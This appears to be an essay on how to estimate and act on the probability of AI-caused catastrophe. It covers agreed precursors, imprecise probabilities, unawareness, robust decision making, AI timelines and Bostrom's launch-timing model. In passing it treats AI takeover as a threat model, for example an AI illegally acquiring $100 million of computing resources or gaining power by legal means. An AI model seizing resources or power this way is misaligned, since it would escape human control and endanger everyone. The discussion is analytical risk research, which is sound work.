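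The known differences between the groups look more like different choices of reference class than different languages. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many theoretical steps. People can argue about such choices and test some of them on other subjects, for example by checking how often long theoretical arguments have predicted events correctly.

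### Precursors agreed in advance

One proposed remedy is for rival camps to agree on precursors, observable events that have to come before the catastrophe. One suggested precursor is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own. The camps would also have to agree beforehand whether seeing the event should raise or lower their estimates.

Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how well this could work. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will agree almost completely about the risk, whether or not the transformation has happened.

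Real disagreements are rarely concentrated in one event. Let E be the theft of computing resources and X the catastrophe. If X can't happen without E, then

P(X) = P(E) × P(X|E).

Suppose a sceptic gives a theft a 5% chance by 2100 and a catastrophe a 4% chance if the theft happens, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 0.2%. A worried expert gives 80% and 30%, which makes it 24%. If 2100 arrives without a theft, they agree that there was no catastrophe. If a theft happens, their estimates of catastrophe rise to 4% and 30%. The expert's estimate is then 7.5 times the sceptic's instead of 120 times, but the gap between them grows from 23.8 percentage points to 26, because they still disagree about what comes after the theft.

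Dividing the formula by P(E) gives P(X|E) = P(X)/P(E), which is larger than P(X) whenever E is uncertain. Anyone who accepts that the theft has to come first must therefore raise their estimate of X on learning that a theft will happen at some point before 2100. Learning that one happened in 2028 could instead lower someone's estimate, because an early theft by a fairly weak system might alarm governments while there was still time to act. People therefore need to agree separately on whether a theft at a particular date would raise or lower their estimates.

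Even people on the same side can be unsure whether an event should raise or lower their estimates of risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In a version that participants answered in about ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe rose to 37% if this happened. In a version meant to take about an hour, it fell to 17%. The wording may have differed slightly between versions, and the group had only 11 people. Still, an event that can move the same group's estimate in either direction is a poor precursor until its members have settled what it means.

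Two camps can agree on a precursor and still be wrong about it. Karger and colleagues warn that short-run forecasts help only if the events people watch lead to the disaster. AI could gain power by legal means without stealing any computers, and the absence of theft would then falsely reassure two camps that had agreed to watch for it.

Finding better precursors takes work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* project, researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for a probability of extinction by AI, and then for plausible events that might signal it. The post proposes that rival laboratories and commentators go further and agree on what a test result will mean before anyone runs the test. They could do this without waiting for governments, and an unwelcome result would then be harder to explain away. With a series of good precursors, the camps could agree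 on how far the world has moved toward catastrophe, but they would still have no data on the final step to extinction.

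## Ranges of probability and decisions that rest on them

A forecaster who can't choose between a framework that gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and one that gives 40% could report the whole range. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, a set or range of probabilities used in place of a single number. Correcting an estimate for model error can also produce an imprecise probability, when nobody can say how large the risk is if the model is wrong.

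Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, explains why ranges are attractive. If a bent coin has landed heads on 83% of thousands of tosses, we should be about 83% confident of heads next time. But suppose a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. We have no statistics or symmetries from which to work out the chance that the next object will be toothpaste. It seems wrong to insist on 54% over 18% or 91%, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems to fit the evidence better.

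Defenders of ranges think that even someone with our evidence and unlimited computing power would have no grounds for a single number. In the usual version of this view, a person has a set of complete, consistent credences and updates each one by Bayes' rule.

### One decision under three rules

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 20. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, buying it saves 20p on average, so it is worth buying when p is above 5%. If p could be anything from 1% to 40%, the range doesn't settle whether to buy the measure, because it includes values both above and below 5%.

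| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | At the midpoint, 20.5%, the measure saves 4.1 | Buy |
| Worst case | The worst average loss is 1 with the measure and 8 without it | Buy |
| Permissive | Buying is best at 40% and not buying is best at 1% | Either |

The best-guess rule depends on how someone picks the guess. A person whose best guess is 3% wouldn't buy.

The worst-case rule can also recommend doing nothing, depending on which dangers people include. Suppose the measure is a pause in AI development that might lead to an equally damaging war, with a probability of up to 50%. The worst average loss from the pause is then 1 + 10 = 11, compared with 8 from doing nothing.

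The permissive rule allows any act that is best under some probability in the range. Allowing both options differs from being indifferent between them, because an indifferent person would buy as soon as the price fell slightly. Here the price could fall from 1 to 0.5, lowering the break-even risk to 2.5%, and the rule would still allow both. People can then decide on other grounds, such as fairness or a promise, but an official can also use the rule as an excuse to do what they had already planned.

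### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on them. His argument uses two bets on some claim H, such as rain tomorrow. Someone offers a person bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about the money and learns nothing new about H between them.

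| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Refusing both bets is a mistake whatever one thinks about H, because taking both guarantees $5. Nobody with a single probability for H would refuse both, since bet A is worth taking if H is less than 60% likely, bet B is worth taking if H is more than 40% likely, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions.

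Someone with a range of 10% to 80% can make the mistake. The permissive rule lets them refuse A because H might be 80% likely, and then refuse B because H might be only 10% likely. The worst-case rule requires them to refuse both if they judge each bet on its own, since A loses $5 on average at 80% and B loses $7.50 on average at 10%. A government could similarly reject a safety program because the risk from AI might be 1%, and a month later reject faster adoption of AI because the risk might be 40%, even though doing both would have left it better off either way.

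A person who acts on the midpoint, 45%, avoids the trap, but would then put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga points out that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact credence, an exact price is just as strange.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about how people should make a series of choices, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can choose sensibly. Someone who follows the worst-case rule can do so here by looking ahead. They can foresee that if they take A, they will also take B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain $5, and that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B and get nothing. So they take A, then B.

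The permissive rule needs a further change. Refusing both bets isn't the best plan under any probability, so a person can rule it out in advance, but after refusing A they would have to accept B. Someone with the same beliefs who was offered only B could turn it down. Many people find it odd that a bet no longer available changes what a person must do when the odds and the money are the same. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) defends imprecision partly by holding that earlier choices can matter.

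Even if Elga is right, his conclusion wouldn't make p(doom) more reliable, because he allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different exact probabilities. If one said 1% and the other said 40%, a listener wouldn't know which figure to use.

### Endpoints and new evidence

A forecaster who can't justify a p(doom) of 12% may find it just as hard to justify a range of 1% to 40%. Small changes to the endpoints often don't matter. For example, a range of 2% to 35% gives the same three verdicts on the safety measure as 1% to 40%. But if the top of the range is 4%, no rule recommends buying the measure, and if it is 6%, the worst-case rule does. A disagreement about whether the risk is 4% or 6% would then become one about whether the range should include 6%.

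New evidence can make a range wider. Suppose something happens that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule raises the 1% to 2.9% and the 40% to 67%, so the range widens from 39 percentage points to 64. The evidence still helps with the decision, because it brings the bottom of the range closer to 5%. If the evidence were a little more than five times as likely, instead of three, the whole range would rise above 5% and all three rules would recommend the measure.

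Evidence can turn an exact probability into a range. Philosophers call this dilation. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of our sight and looks at the next object in the stranger's bag. The friend then truthfully tells us either that the coin landed heads if and only if the object is toothpaste, or that it landed heads if and only if the object isn't. Our probability of heads changes from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 80% if we hear the first message, or 20% to 90% if we hear the second.

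Someone following the worst-case rule would have paid up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. After hearing either message, they would pay at most $10 or $20. Because they know this in advance, they might prefer not to hear the message, even though it is true. Defenders of ranges reply that the message ties the coin's result to a bag we know almost nothing about, so we should no longer be sure that the chance of heads is 50%. A forecaster with an exact estimate of AI risk could be in the same position after discovering that the risk depends on whether a million copies of a program will act as one agent.

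### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Unawareness means not having thought of some possibilities at all, as opposed to finding them unlikely. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who wrote the 2021 book *Beyond Uncertainty*, examine how people's beliefs should change when they become aware of new possibilities. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he sees her going into his best friend's house. He suspects an affair. Then someone suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for him.

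The man can't use Bayes' rule to take account of the suggestion, because he had never given the party a probability. One proposed rule shrinks the probabilities of all the old possibilities in proportion to make room for the new one. If he thought an affair was three times as likely as ordinary friendship, he would still think so. Steele and Stefánsson object that the party explains what he saw without an affair, so an affair should now seem less likely compared with ordinary friendship. A new idea about AI can likewise change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Someone who had never considered that AI might have the wrong goals might want to build superintelligence quickly to protect humanity from other dangers.

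DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, can't compare the total consequences of their options. In *Cluelessness*, he argues that to prefer one act for its total consequences, we need reason to expect that a better-informed version of ourselves, able to add them all up, would find that it does more good. We have no such reason if we understand the consequences too crudely, and he thinks our understanding of effects across the whole future is always that crude.

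Suppose the safety measure also has side effects nobody has thought of, worth anything from −10 to +10. Even if everybody agreed that the risk was exactly 40%, the measure would be worth between −3 and 17 overall, so we still wouldn't know whether to buy it.

If the unknown good and bad effects cancelled out, the measure would be worth 7. DiGiovanni objects to assuming this, because not knowing whether their net effect is good or bad is different from knowing that it is zero. We also tend to notice possibilities that interest us, so the ones we have missed may differ in kind from the ones we have noticed.

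Richard Ngo has objected that ordinary decisions also have unknown effects, yet nobody thinks we are clueless when we make them. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details, and that picking a friend's birthday present usually doesn't depend on such choices. By that test, much depends on how large the unknown effects might be. If the measure's side effects were worth between −5 and +5, the measure would be worth at least 2 at a 40% risk, and we should buy it. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore much more persuasive about the welfare of everyone who will ever live than about how many people AI will kill in the next 30 years. He also accepts that reasons such as honesty and compassion can guide us even where total consequences can't.

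### The case for a best guess

People have to act even if their evidence is poor. A best guess always gives them an answer, and it protects them from Elga's trap. Someone who faces 100 decisions with equal stakes and guesses right 52 times comes out ahead by four, so a guess only has to be slightly better than chance to be worth following.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody has shown our guesses about the far future are better than chance, and that shared biases might make them worse than chance. Having to choose doesn't give us evidence about which choice does more good. Both points seem right, but they also apply to anyone who wants to ignore the guess. If we knew our guesses were usually wrong, we could do better by doing the opposite, so a guess is useless only if we have no idea whether it is better or worse than chance.

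The safety measure is worth buying if the probability is above 5%, so a guess only has to be on the correct side of that threshold. Someone whose best guess is 20% can reasonably buy the measure without believing that 20% is more accurate than 10%, since both figures support buying it. If the measure cost 3, it would be worth buying only above 15%, and they would need a better reason to trust the 20%.

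### Looking for the conditions in which a policy fails

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for long-range problems such as water supply, where experts disagree about which model to use. Analysts list several candidate policies and many models of the future, then test every policy in every model. For each future, they measure a policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. Then they search for the conditions that produce high regret, revise the policies to deal with them, and run the models again. They consider likelihood only at the end, when they ask how probable those conditions would have to be to change the decision.

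Another policy is to wait for a warning before taking the safety measure. This policy costs 0.2 for monitoring, plus 1 for the measure if a warning shows that the catastrophe is coming. Suppose there are no false alarms, but the warning might not come in time. The table shows each policy's average cost in four possible futures.

| Future | Don't buy | Buy now | Wait for a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
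| 1% risk, 90% chance of a warning | 0.2 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 40% risk, 90% chance of a warning | 8 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 40% risk, 10% chance of a warning | 8 | 1 | 7.44 |
| 40% risk, 90% chance of a warning, but the measure doesn't work | 8 | 9 | 8.56 |

The largest regret is 7 for not buying, 6.44 for waiting and 1 for buying now. Not buying fails when the risk is high and the measure works, and waiting fails when the risk is high and no warning comes. Buying now never does very badly in these futures, though it wastes money if the risk is low or the measure is useless.

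The search also shows that it is worth finding out how likely a warning is. With a 90% chance of a warning, waiting is the cheapest policy for any risk between about 1% and 28%, which covers most of the disputed range. With a 10% chance, buying now is cheaper than waiting once the risk is above 4.4%. People who can't agree on the risk might still make progress on whether a warning would come in time, for instance by studying how soon evaluators have noticed dangerous abilities in AI systems, or by agreeing on precursors in advance.

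This method still requires judgment, because someone has to choose which futures to include. Suppose we add a future in which the risk is 1%, the chance of a warning is 90%, and the measure itself causes the catastrophe. Buying now would cost 21 in that future, compared with 0.2 for not buying and about 0.4 for waiting. The largest regret for buying now rises to 20.8, so waiting becomes the option whose largest regret is smallest. A policy may therefore look robust only because nobody included a future in which it does badly.

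### Planning for early and late AI

Toby Ord applies similar thinking to the date of transformative AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). By transformative AI, he means roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range is three to 100 years from now. He thinks lasting disagreement among well-informed experts should lead everyone to spread their probability widely.

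A broad distribution differs from an imprecise probability because it gives every date a definite chance. Ord uses his broad distribution to decide whether a book about AI is worth writing. He expects a book to take about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. If that chance could be anything from 10% to 60%, the book would keep between 40% and 90% of its value, and whether to write it would depend on how good the author's other options were.

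Ord warns politicians against choosing whichever date in the credible range suits them, though the permissive rule would allow it. He compares politicians who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wants governments to prepare more for AI arriving early. But he worries that people who already work on AI safety neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field.

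Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines*. He accepts that the date is uncertain but thinks most people in the field should focus on AI arriving soon. His reasons are that fewer people are working on that possibility than will be working on the problem later, that it is more dangerous, and that plans for it can rely on a world much like today's. He also expects work aimed at early AI to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late AI would be if it comes early. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

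Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) had already argued that preventing an AI takeover may be worth more if AI comes later. It estimates that, provided AI doesn't take over, the future is 30–50% more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027. One reason is that a slower transition would make it harder for a few people to seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the earlier case. The note concludes that experienced researchers can probably reduce the risk by that much more if AI comes early, and should focus on that case, while donors, who need time to spend large sums well, should focus on later AI.

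These comparisons leave out how likely each date is, which can reverse the advice. Suppose work aimed at early AI helps only if AI comes early, work aimed at late AI helps only if it comes late, and the first does twice as much good when it helps. Work on early AI is then better if the chance of early AI is above one third. Someone who puts that chance between 20% and 60% can't tell which work is better. The case for early AI has become stronger since Ord wrote. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. At those odds, a plan that works only if AI arrives by then would still be a gamble.

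### Pairing scenarios with estimates

*Dark Speculation* proposes reducing unawareness by imagining new disasters. It divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An agency would write a detailed story about an AI disaster, and insurance underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would publish the results and start again with a new story. Each round would move one disaster out of the unimagined group.

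The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the hour and the wind. *Dark Speculation* proposes keeping the writers and underwriters independent, and argues that detailed stories can restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency.

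Detail helps partly because each added condition makes a story less likely. However, experiments on support theory suggest that people overestimate specific possibilities when they judge them one at a time, so the total of the underwriters' figures could be too high.

Even accurate estimates for each scenario would mainly raise the bottom of the range. If there are ten scenarios, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 0.6% chance, the total risk is at least 6%, which is enough to justify the safety measure. The top of the range could still be far higher than 6%, because the total leaves out any scenarios the writers haven't imagined.

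### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the best launch date for different levels of risk. He starts with the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

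(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97%. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting may be better than either if safety research is making progress. Suppose research reduces the remaining risk by a tenth each year, while about 2.5% of people die from other causes. One year's delay improves the chance of a safe launch by 0.1x, but about 2.5% of the people who would have benefited from a safe launch die first. Delay is therefore worthwhile roughly when

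0.1x > 0.025 × (1 − x),

or when x is above 20%. At a 1% risk, people alive today would do best to launch at once. At 40%, they should wait about seven years, until the risk has fallen to 20%. The range from the safety example thus becomes a range of delays from zero to seven years.

Bostrom finds that an early launch is favored when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many of his cases the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the support for speeding up AI in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

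The results depend heavily on whose interests count. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he left out the perspective of minimizing existential risk. Suppose the future generations that extinction would prevent matter K times as much as the long lives of everyone alive today, and waiting creates no other risk to them. At a 1% risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if 0.001 × (1 + K) is more than about 0.025, that is, if K is above roughly 24. Many people who worry about extinction think K is in the millions. They would favor delay at both ends of the 1% to 40% range, so narrowing the range would change only how long they would want to wait.
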